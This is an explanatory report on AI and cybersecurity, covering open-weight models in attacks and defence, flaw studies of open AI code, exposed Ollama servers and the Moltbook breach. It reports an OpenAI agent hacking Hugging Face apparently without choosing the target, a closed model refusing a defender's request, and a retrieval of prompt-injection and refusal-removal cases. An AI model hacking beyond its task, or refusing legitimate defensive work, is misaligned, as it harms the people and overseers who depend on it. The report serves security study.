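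Lambert's evidence depends on GLM-5.3 being as capable as Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's index of cyber ability placed GLM-5.3 level with older closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a later Mythos model, came out on 4 November, five days after Lambert's second post. If the index is right, the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about the effects of an open model as capable as Mythos, which could be observed only from November. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

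### The case that open weights matter more

The most direct case on the other side is Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published about a week after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues that open models help attackers more by giving them secrecy than by giving them skill. A criminal who uses a closed model has to keep creating fake accounts and finding ways around its refusals. Even if that works, the developer's logs record the methods and targets, and investigators can read them later. Saxe thinks this risk had kept many attackers from using AI agents.

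In his view, GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open model widely seen as able to carry out long tasks on its own. Attackers could easily train away its refusals and run it on eight data-centre graphics chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Compressed versions would need less hardware. He expected an underground market for hosting such models to emerge, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords, and thought attackers would probably automate their work in earnest before the end of the year.

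Uren (2026) reached a similar conclusion that month. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had implied in a warning that governments could no longer limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Uren agreed because open models had nearly caught up.

The NCSC's account supports Saxe in one respect. The attacks the NCSC saw relied on familiar weaknesses, which an agent can find without Mythos's ability to discover new flaws. A weaker model that is cheap and can run continuously would be enough, and such models were available with open weights by June. The debate about an open Mythos may therefore have set the threshold for dangerous capability too high.

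Other evidence fits Saxe's argument less well. If logging scared attackers away from closed models, they should have switched once GLM-5.2 gave them an alternative. Yet the attacker in September still paid for Claude, exploit_agent called leading models, and the NCSC found resellers operating in November. For some attackers, the extra ability or convenience of a closed model seems to outweigh the risk of being watched. But investigators are least likely to discover attackers who run models privately, so the known cases can't show how many switched.

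Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares Saxe's concern about monitoring. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes his warning that it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open models or to "monitor their usage". But he does not want to ban them. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wants mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI goes further, saying the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web.

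### Open models in defence

Saxe himself opposes restrictions. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that they would mostly hurt defenders, who outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. He says defenders also control the software under attack, so they can have a model check it before release. He thinks they have more to gain from AI, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation without it. He also points out that models have been able to write convincing scam messages for years without transforming crime.

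In the best-known case of an open model helping defenders, an AI agent from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face's platform in July 2026, apparently without having chosen it as a target. Forlini reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help fend off the attack after a closed model refused. Questions about malicious code can look the same whether an investigator or an attacker asks them, so an open model that refuses very little is useful to both.

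A closed model carried out this intrusion, so keeping the weights private did not prevent it. A developer's control over its model helps only when the developer notices what the model is doing. Without an open model, a defender would have depended on one company's safeguards while another company's model was inside the defender's systems.

It was still one incident, and Forlini doesn't say how much GLM-5.2 sped up the response. Closed developers could also meet this need by approving defenders in advance. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models. A company that hasn't registered before an attack begins may still find an open model quicker to use.

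Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Amodei also disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*.

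The NCSC leans the same way. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes can do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent fails a thousand times loses a few dollars, but a hospital whose agent shuts down the wrong server may have to turn patients away.

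### What data would settle it?

The existing figures show that zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them) became more common in 2026, but they can't isolate the effect of open weights. Google counted 22 in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Z.ai had promised to release GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so that model can explain little of the increase. GLM-5.2 might have contributed, but so might closed models or attackers working without AI.

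Counts of newly discovered flaws are even harder to interpret, because defenders find flaws too. At the start of November, officials described a surge in discoveries without a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because the attacks the NCSC described used old weaknesses rather than the newly discovered ones.

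The most useful evidence would be records of which model each attacker used and how they got access to it. Incident reports could record whether the attacker ran an open model on a private machine, used one through a host, used a legitimate or stolen account with a closed developer, or bought resold access. Closed developers could also publish how many accounts they ban for hacking each month. If Saxe is right, those bans should fall after a strong open model comes out, as attackers move to private machines, while the total number of attacks rises. If bans and attacks both keep rising at their earlier pace, open models have probably made less difference.

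Researchers could also compare the number of successful attacks and the losses in the months before and after each major release: GLM-5.2 in June, GLM-5.3 in late August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. They would need to allow for new frameworks and closed models that arrived at the same time. For example, attackers took up ARTEX in August, the same month GLM-5.3 came out. It would also help to know how many flaws defenders fixed with open models, and how much sooner they contained intrusions.

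Lambert and the people he criticises would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a step change. Lambert's threshold, the failure of public infrastructure, is high, and attackers could do a lot of damage to small firms without reaching it.

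## Does open AI code get less security attention than it needs?

Open AI code probably gets less security attention than it needs. Most of the software that runs open-weight models is open source, so anyone can check it for flaws. But AI tools still ship with many ordinary, preventable flaws, and few model developers keep the packages they depend on up to date. The main studies didn't examine closed code, so the evidence doesn't show that open AI code is less secure than closed code. It also doesn't clearly show that AI projects are less secure than other open-source software.

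### The many-reviewers argument

The traditional security argument for open source is that public code gets more reviewers. Programmers call this Linus's law, after the creator of Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A user who notices a problem can read the code, find the cause and propose a fix, while a customer of closed software has to wait for the vendor.

Public scrutiny helped expose an attack on Ultralytics, a package for AI models, after attackers hid cryptocurrency miners in its releases. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users publicly reported a discrepancy in the published package. Developers of other software that relied on Ultralytics separately reported mining activity, and people used the main discussion thread to diagnose the attack and share ways to limit the damage.

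However, making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws in open-source libraries. With little or no prompting, it found more than 500 serious flaws that nobody had reported, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (2026) reports that some had gone undetected for decades in software used by large companies and critical infrastructure.

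Careful review takes time and skill, and AI projects need a lot of it because they grow quickly, change often and rely on many other packages. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted 482 packages across the code of 52 open large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. About 60% of the packages appeared in only one model's code, so a reviewer who checks only the most common packages will miss most of them.

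A project can also become popular before its team has basic security procedures. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, drew up an incident response plan during a GitHub training programme, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. Maintainers, who look after a project and approve changes to it, told GitHub they needed knowledge, tools and expert support.

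### What kinds of flaws do AI tools have?

Most flaws in AI tools are familiar ones. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 GitHub Security Advisories, which are public notices about flaws in open-source packages. The advisories date from January 2025 to January 2026 and matched searches for general terms such as "llm", the names of AI companies and models, or the names of tools such as Ollama and vLLM.

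A keyword can appear by chance, so the researchers also looked at what each of the 133 affected packages does. They found that 84 packages, which accounted for 226 of the advisories, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, which accounted for 34 advisories, were supporting software that AI systems often use, such as databases. The other 33 packages had little to do with language models.

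Each advisory normally names one or more weaknesses from a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. These were the ten most common:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | The program runs an attacker's text as if it were program code | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | Loading a saved object from an untrusted source runs code hidden in it | 22 |
| Command injection | An attacker's text changes a command that the program issues | 22 |
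| Operating-system command injection | An attacker's text changes a command to the operating system | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | A web page runs an attacker's script in another user's browser | 19 |
| Path traversal | A specially written file path reaches files outside the permitted folder | 18 |
| Inefficient pattern matching | Specially written text makes a search take extremely long | 14 |
| Unlimited allocation | A user can claim memory or other resources without a limit | 12 |
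| Uncontrolled consumption | A user can exhaust the resources that the program needs | 11 |
| SQL injection | An attacker's text changes a database query | 11 |

The two kinds of command injection together appear 41 times, more than any other weakness. Unsafe deserialization is the problem with pickle files, and one of the advisories reports it in vLLM. Programmers knew about all of these mistakes long before language models became popular, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding flaw.

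That result is partly due to the catalogue, which sorts flaws by the mistake in the code. An advisory will still list an old kind of mistake even if an attacker can reach it through a model. To see what part models played, two of the researchers separately labelled a random sample of 100 of the 260 advisories about AI packages and their supporting software. They used a list of AI-specific risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

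The most common label was supply chain, at 44%. It covers risks from the models, data, tools and packages that an AI system relies on. Many of these advisories describe an accidental flaw, such as a missing login check, in a component that other developers build on, so the figure does not mean that attackers had tampered with 44% of the packages.

Excessive agency, where a model has more freedom or permissions than is safe, came next at 20%. Prompt injection, where someone's input makes the model behave in ways its operator did not intend, was at 18%. An example is an invoice that contains instructions to an accountancy firm's agent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had multiple labels.

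Seven advisories involved prompt injection, excessive agency and unsafe handling of a model's output together. In a typical case, an attacker's text influences what the model sends to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command without the software checking it first. The coding mistake is ordinary command injection, which a programmer can fix by checking the input. But someone who sees only "command injection" would not learn that an attacker could trigger the flaw through text that the model reads.

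About two-thirds of the 295 advisories were rated high or critical in severity, and about four in five had a fix when the researchers collected the data.

### How long do flaws last?

Liu and colleagues collected 890 known flaws in the packages that the 52 models used. Half of the flaws had existed for more than 56.2 months, nearly five years, before anyone disclosed them. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that the packages behind language models may get less scrutiny.

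The comparison is weaker than it looks, because three packages account for 71% of the flaws: TensorFlow (a machine-learning library), Django (a tool for building websites) and Ansible (a tool for automating server management). The 56.2-month figure therefore mostly reflects three large, long-lived projects, two of which aren't AI software. The researchers also measured from the first affected release, so a flaw from a project's early years counts as old no matter how many people have looked for flaws since.

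The same data show a better record on repairs. Developers had fixed 69% of the flaws before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median wait of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3%. In the earlier Python study, according to Liu and colleagues, developers fixed about 41% of flaws only after disclosure. By this measure, the packages behind language models did better than Python packages in general.

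Developers often didn't update their models' code to use the repaired package versions. Of the 33 models that listed the package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any security-related fix. When developers updated a package for security reasons, half of the updates came within 11 days of the safe version's release, but the slowest took 502 days.

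A listed flaw isn't always a danger, because the model's code may never use the faulty part of the package. Some of the 52 projects are several years old, and if nobody runs their code any more, an outdated package does little harm. But a developer who copies an old project as a starting point may also copy its list of package versions.

### Problems that never become advisories

Official advisories leave out most of what developers discuss about security. Nguyen and colleagues collected more than 2.2 million posts about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub, and trained a small language model to pick out those about security. They found 312,868 such posts, of which only 320, about one in a thousand, were linked to a CVE number.

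Most of the other posts do not describe secret vulnerabilities. The researchers counted anything that threatened a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including accidents. About a third of the 753 posts they read closely concerned incompatible software, such as a program that crashed because it did not recognise a file type. The security problems were often familiar. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times, and 24% of the posts raised dependency problems, including outdated packages with known flaws.

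Developers had far more answers for ordinary software than for models and data:

| Area | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and packages | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers can usually replace an outdated package with a newer version. They have no equivalent fix for a model that follows an attacker's instructions, so they changed the wording of prompts or added filters, which left the weakness in place. More reviewers would help with outdated packages, but it is less clear that they would help with this weakness in models.

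Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how long repairs took. They mention that a flaw can take up to 392 days to appear in an official database, but that figure comes from a 2018 study, which predates today's AI tools.

### Were the most popular AI projects the least secure?

Help Net Security's *Is an open-source AI vulnerability next?* (May 2024) said that recent research had found that more popular open-source AI tools tend to be less secure, but it did not name the research. The likely source is a June 2023 report by the security company Rezilion, which the news site CSO Online covered under the headline *Most popular generative AI projects on GitHub are the least secure*.

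Rezilion rated 50 popular projects with the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that scores a project's security practices from 0 to 10. The average was 4.60, according to the company's own summary, *The Risk of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Security Boulevard, 2023). The most popular project, Auto-GPT, had more than 140,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and scored 3.7.

These results don't establish that popular projects are less secure. *Unveiling the Risks*, an outside account of the research, reports that Rezilion chose only projects less than about eight months old with at least 3,000 stars. Without a comparison group of less popular AI projects, the company could not show what difference popularity made. The projects were also less than four months old on average, and a new project may score badly just because its developers haven't set up their security practices yet.

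Rezilion called 4.60 low "by any standard", but older software doesn't score much higher. *OpenSSF Scorecard Average of 5.4 Out of 10* (2026) reports an average of 5.4 from an analysis of 1,511 packages by the security company Chainguard. The Scorecard also measures security practices rather than flaws in the code, so a low-scoring project could still have sound code.

Liu and colleagues' later data suggest that popularity helps get flaws fixed. Fixed flaws were in packages with a median of about 63,000 stars, compared with about 13,000 for unfixed flaws. The packages that the models used most had an average of 32 known flaws, compared with 12 for the least used, although the overall correlation was weak and could have been due to chance. Both patterns would make sense if more people look for and fix flaws in popular packages.

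### Do more known flaws mean worse code?

A long list of known flaws can mean that developers were careless or that reviewers were thorough. In October 2024, researchers reported more than three dozen flaws in open-source AI tools. *Security Vulnerabilities in Open-Source AI and ML Models Exposed* (Apostol, 2024) traces the findings to Huntr, a platform for bug bounties, which pay people who find flaws. The flaws existed before anyone reported them, so the longer list did not mean that the tools had become less safe.

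Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds security work on open-source software, saw the same effect when it added fuzzing to a project. Fuzzing means automatically running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. It found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of which mattered for security. The project was becoming safer, but the higher number of known bugs would have made it seem to be getting worse.

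Shifat and colleagues' 295 advisories can't show whether AI tools get too little security attention, because the study did not compare them with advisories for other software. A similar sample from ordinary web packages might contain just as many injection flaws. The study also had no comparison group of closed-source software. A company that finds a flaw in its own hosted service can fix it without publishing anything, so closed software can have fewer publicly listed flaws without being safer.

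A fairer test would run one AI bug-finder, with the same budget per project, on AI and non-AI projects matched by age, size and programming language. Researchers could then compare how many confirmed flaws it found and how long developers took to fix them. Until recently this would have been difficult, because human reviewers vary so much in skill and effort. For closed code, companies would have to run the same test themselves and publish the results.

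### Who checks what the AI finds?

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws, but someone still has to check each report. The experience of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, shows how much work this can be. Curl has billions of installations and is one of the most heavily reviewed open-source projects, though it isn't an AI tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the project's experience in an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

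At first, people sent curl reports that AI had made up. In one, the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the reported crash did not happen. Rejecting such reports many times a day wore the team down, and on 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. The reports then improved but kept coming in large numbers. Many described real bugs that weren't security flaws, and some were duplicates because several people had run the same tools.

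Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones. According to Stenberg, the team needs hours or days to understand each issue and decide whether it affects security. The fix is then usually quick, but reports rarely include one. A volunteer with one free day a week would fall behind if two such reports arrived each week.

A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI contributions affect large projects most and that maintainers of those projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Small projects may get too little attention, since Liu and colleagues found that flaws were more likely to stay unfixed in less popular packages. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools are creating more review work while many projects lack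 reliable funding.

One solution is for companies to check AI bug reports before sending them to maintainers. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects. That is about 16 reports per project, which a small team might manage. Wolf and Cochran think maintainers need repairs more than longer lists of flaws. Technology companies have also begun to form coalitions to secure open-source software, according to Poireault (2026) in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

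Maintainers also have less time to respond, because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this weakens the practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are adding to the backlog of security problems and the work of updating components.

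### Can AI prove that code is safe?

AI may also reduce the need for repeated review by proving that some kinds of flaw are absent. Fuzzing can try only some of the possible inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

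The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The team turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements, and Claude had to prove that the test program would never crash, whatever the input. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can check them automatically, so nobody has to read them all.

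Anthropic's work on using AI to formally verify existing software found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The libraries examined had already been through more automated testing than most open-source code, so less-tested projects may well have more bugs of this kind.

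EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specific test programs, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Other programs may use the same libraries in ways the tests don't cover. Most servers also use different processors, so the proofs don't directly apply to the versions of the libraries they run.

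For AI tools, proofs like these would help most with low-level machine-learning libraries. Three kinds of memory error that can crash a program made up 161 of the 890 flaws that Liu and colleagues collected. But nearly nine in ten of Shifat and colleagues' advisories concerned packages from the main Python and JavaScript registries, and those languages prevent most memory errors automatically. The most common flaw in the advisories was command injection, which can let an attacker run a command without crashing the program. To prove that an agent is safe from command injection, its developers would first have to specify which commands it may run and whose instructions it may follow.

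## How do inexperienced developers come to release vulnerable AI tools?

Inexperienced developers mostly release vulnerable AI tools by following instructions that produce a working tool but leave it insecure. Beginners can tell when a chatbot fails to answer, but they may not notice that it lacks a login, because no error message appears. Tool makers add to the problem with unsafe default settings, and experienced developers make many of the same mistakes.

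Suppose an accountant at the twenty-person firm offers to build its AI assistant. She has never released software. She plans to run an open-weight model on a rented server and have an AI coding agent write the rest.

### Copying a setup guide

The accountant chooses Ollama as her inference server and looks for a guide. The guide she finds partly determines whether strangers can reach her server. Some researchers have written that Ollama is open to the network by default, while SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes it as closed to other machines until someone changes a setting.

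The documentation shows why they disagree. Ollama says that the program, when installed directly, accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But many people install it through Docker, which runs software in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). The standard command on Ollama's *Docker* page publishes the program's port (the numbered channel it uses for network traffic) without restricting it to the same computer. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that this is "insecure by default", because it makes the port available to the outside world as well.

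Ready-made packages can also change Ollama's default network setting. A template for Unraid, an operating system for home servers, sets Ollama to listen on every network connection unless the user restricts it.

The same setting is riskier on a rented server than on a home network. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so only people on the home network can reach the model. The accountant's rented server has a public address, so without a separate firewall anyone on the internet can connect to it.

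### Opening a local service to the internet

If the accountant installed Ollama directly, the assistant works on her computer, but a colleague who tries it from another computer gets an error. She can fix this by changing one setting. However, centron's *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026) points out that the change turns "an unauthenticated local API into an unauthenticated network API". An API is the interface through which other programs send requests, and this one doesn't check who is sending them. Ollama's instructions for sharing the server over a network, or through a tunnel to the internet, don't include a step for adding a login.

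A stranger who finds the server can see which models it holds and run them at the firm's expense. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) also lists model theft and remote attacks on the machine as risks. Stealing a model that anyone can download does little harm unless the firm has fine-tuned its copy on client files.

Over 293 days, the security research group SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 7.23 million observations of Ollama servers reachable from the internet. These came from 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

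Most of the hosts did not stay online for long, and about 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13% of the total, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. SentinelLABS considers these steady hosts the most attractive to attackers, who could use them to write spam or phishing messages without paying for computing or passing through a provider's monitoring. At least 201 hosts had standing instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards.

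Nearly half of the hosts advertised tool calling, which a model needs to work as an agent. This is the study's most worrying figure, but it doesn't mean that half of the hosts could act on their owners' files. A model may be able to request a tool even if nobody has connected one, and the program that carries out the request may run on a different machine.

### What can a scan show?

A scan can show that a server at a given address responded as Ollama does, and which models it listed. An open port alone is not enough to identify the software, because other programs may use the same port. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) therefore required evidence from both the application and the model before confirming an exposed server. It found only one, but most of the devices it examined were routers, which people rarely use to run language models.

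The number of hosts doesn't measure the number of owners. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, they would have counted a home computer more than once if its address changed. Some hosts may also have been decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. But the scan would have missed servers that were online only between its checks.

A scan also cannot show who made the mistake. SentinelLABS found 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Those hosts could belong to hobbyists, professionals experimenting at home, or small firms that use the same providers. When the researchers grouped the networks differently, the largest cloud companies had 32% of the hosts, the same share as telecom and residential networks. They could not classify between 16% and 19% of the hosts.

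### Leaving out the login

A server that answers a scan may still require a password before it does any work. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes how the security company Intruder went beyond scanning in 2026 to find out how many servers don't require one. The Hacker News published a version of the results in May.

Intruder searched the public logs of website certificates for names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". It found about two million hosts with about one million exposed services. The team sent the word "Hello" to each Ollama server it found with a model attached. About 31% of these servers replied, which showed that anyone could use the ones that did.

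Other AI tools had far fewer open installations:

| Tool | Purpose | Found online | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs models | over 5,200 | 1,652 | about 31% |
| Langflow | Builds agents | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agents and chatbots | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | Provides a chat page for models | over 12,000 | 24 | about 0.2% |

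The replies gave some idea of what the Ollama servers were for. One described a health adviser and another an assistant for managing cloud systems. Ollama doesn't store conversations, so an open server doesn't automatically reveal past ones. But Marr found chat pages where visitors could read other people's conversations, and Flowise installations that displayed a company's prompts and workflows. An intruder could have changed those workflows to collect users' data or give users false answers.

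Marr thinks the problem is growing, because Cisco found in September 2025 that 18% of exposed Ollama servers were open in this way. But the rise from 18% to 31% may not be real, because the two companies may have sampled different kinds of server. Intruder's sample leaned towards servers with a web name, and would have missed many of the home machines in SentinelLABS's count.

### Storing keys where others can read them

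The accountant's assistant also needs access to the firm's email and document store. Each service gives her an API key, a secret string that works like a password for programs. The easiest way to connect the assistant is to paste the keys into its code. Anyone who can read the code can then use the keys, and if she publishes the project on GitHub, anyone on the internet can read it.

Some tool makers teach this habit. Marr found AI projects with passwords written into their setup examples, so everyone who copied an example unchanged would have the same password. Intruder also found chatbots that displayed their owners' keys for Anthropic's Claude in plain text. A thief could use such a key to run up the owner's bill or to send abusive requests that Anthropic would trace to the owner.

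Intruders can use stored credentials without seeing them. One open Flowise installation hid the values of its many stored credentials from visitors, but a visitor could still have used the connected tools, which would have logged in with those credentials.

Experienced programmers also store keys insecurely. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues asked 44 professional developers to write a program that counts the unread messages in a Gmail inbox, with the user's permission. Participants either wrote the program's secret into the code or kept it in an unencrypted file, even though they could consult the internet and knew that the researchers would judge security.

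### Giving an agent broad permissions

When the accountant connects the assistant to the document store, she can give it access to one folder or to everything. Narrow permissions cause errors whenever she forgets something the assistant needs, while full access works the first time. But full access also means that anyone who can talk to the assistant can ask it for any client's file.

Intruder found a Flowise installation on the open internet that had no login and offered tools that could write files and run code. Marr thinks a visitor could probably have used them to run programs on the server. He also observed that AI tools often lack proper access controls, so a person who gets into a bot may get access to everything the bot can reach.

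An attacker may not need technical skill to get private data from an AI server. SentinelLABS saw servers whose mix of models suggested they were retrieving information from private documents. If such a server has no access controls, a stranger could ask it to summarise an internal project.

### Accepting generated code without review

The accountant can't judge the code her coding agent writes, so she checks only that the assistant answers questions before releasing it. Programmers call this vibe coding, which means describing what the software should do and accepting the result with little or no review. Several research groups have measured how often such code is safe.

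In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each project, a human programmer had written a feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. They ran one set of tests to see whether the feature worked and another to see whether the flaw had returned.

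The study tested four models in three agent programs. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the program SWE-agent, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. In one task, its password check answered faster in some cases than in others. An ordinary user would never notice the difference, but an attacker could have used it to work out which usernames existed.

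Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six newer models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. They built three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, asking for a function, a file and a larger part of the project. The instructions never mentioned security. The models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%.

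| Test | Tasks | Best model or agent | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 186 in Python | Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent | 12.9% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 in C and C++ | best of several agents and models | 23.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 450 in seven languages | Claude Fable 5 | 25.1% |

The SecureVibeBench result comes from *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on the security of coding agents.

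A closed model would not have helped the accountant much. In Wu and colleagues' test, the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.7%, compared with about 21% for the open-weight GLM-5.3 and about 16% for the open-weight Kimi K3. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. One Qwen model was both tested and used to help build the test, but it scored in the middle of the group.

One of Kimi's failures shows why passing functional tests doesn't mean a program is secure. Asked to rebuild a service that imports uploaded archives, the model wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks of its own. The program passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests because of unsafe deserialization, the same weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the same files more safely.

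The researchers chose features that people had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest of them, so these rates don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. Much ordinary code, such as a function that formats a date, offers few opportunities for security flaws. The tests also can't show that AI writes worse code than people, because the tasks came from flaws in existing software.

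The security company Veracode reports a higher rate in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Models avoided the flaw in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report. Veracode says the 2026 round had 80 tasks and 11 new models, and that GPT-5.5 did best at 68%. Veracode sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such findings. Its average also depends heavily on which flaws it tests for. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection but only 15% on cross-site scripting.

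A beginner can make secure code more likely by asking for it. When Wu and colleagues repeated their test with an added sentence telling the agent to avoid vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2% and GLM-5.3's from about 21% to 38.2%, with almost no change in how often the code worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved. Newer models seem to make better use of such advice. In the earlier test by Zhao and colleagues, even naming the exact type of flaw to avoid raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

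The reminder helped least where the agent lacked information. Without the reminder, the six models handled memory errors correctly in about 34% of attempts but prevented the release of private information in fewer than 1%. Adding it hardly changed the privacy figure. A careful programmer can prevent a memory error by looking at the code, but protecting private information also requires knowing which information is private. The accountant knows that one client must never see another's tax return, but she may not think to tell the agent.

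### How Moltbook exposed its users' data

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular at the end of January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and said AI had turned a plan for the site into a working product. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that its researchers found within minutes of browsing the site that they could read and change its entire database.

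The site stored its data with Supabase, an open-source database service that is popular with vibe coders. The researchers found the site's Supabase key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Supabase allows developers to make this kind of key public, which is safe as long as they also set up row-level security, rules about which records each user may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could read and change the whole database.

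The database held about 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. An attacker could have used the tokens to post as any agent on the site. Some of the conversations contained users' OpenAI keys, so the leak also put their OpenAI accounts at risk. The researchers could also edit posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in them for the thousands of agents that read them.

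Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but Wiz's researchers could still edit posts and later found more exposed tables. The final fix came at 01:00, just over three hours after the first message. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same fault, which 404 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

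Nobody at Moltbook noticed the missing rules, probably because the site worked well enough to attract a large audience. Wiz doesn't say which AI tool wrote the code, or whether the founder asked it about security. It also doesn't describe the founder as a beginner, and someone who knows a lot about software may still let AI write all the code without checking the result.

### Is inexperience the cause?

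Inexperience probably contributes, but studies of developers have found only a small effect. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers gave each working program one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

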